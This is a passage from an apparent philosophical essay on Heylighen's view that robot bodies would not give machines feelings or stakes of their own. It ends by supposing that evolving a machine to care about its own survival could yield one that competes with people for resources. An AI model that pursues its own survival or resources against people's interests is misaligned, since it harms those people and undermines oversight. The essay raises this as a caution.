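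4. Sensors and limbs could therefore help a robot connect words with things, but they would not make anything good or bad for the robot itself.

Heylighen thinks engineers are far from building a machine as sensitive and self-maintaining as an organism, though he does not claim that only biological organisms could have feelings.

His argument seems reasonable as a warning against expecting too much from robot bodies, but it is less clear that an agent needs feelings to give rest the right weight. People born unable to feel pain can still judge accurately how painful something is from a written description. An agent likewise needs information about someone else's state, and data can supply much of that.

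Having its own value mechanisms could even make an agent worse at judging what people find comfortable. A machine that had to keep its processors cool might treat warmth as a threat. Heylighen also traces selfishness and the drive for dominance to natural selection among organisms competing for resources, and thinks current AI systems are safer because they lack this history. Developers who tried to evolve a machine that cared about its own survival might produce one that competed with people for resources before they produced one that understood why a tired person wants to lie down.
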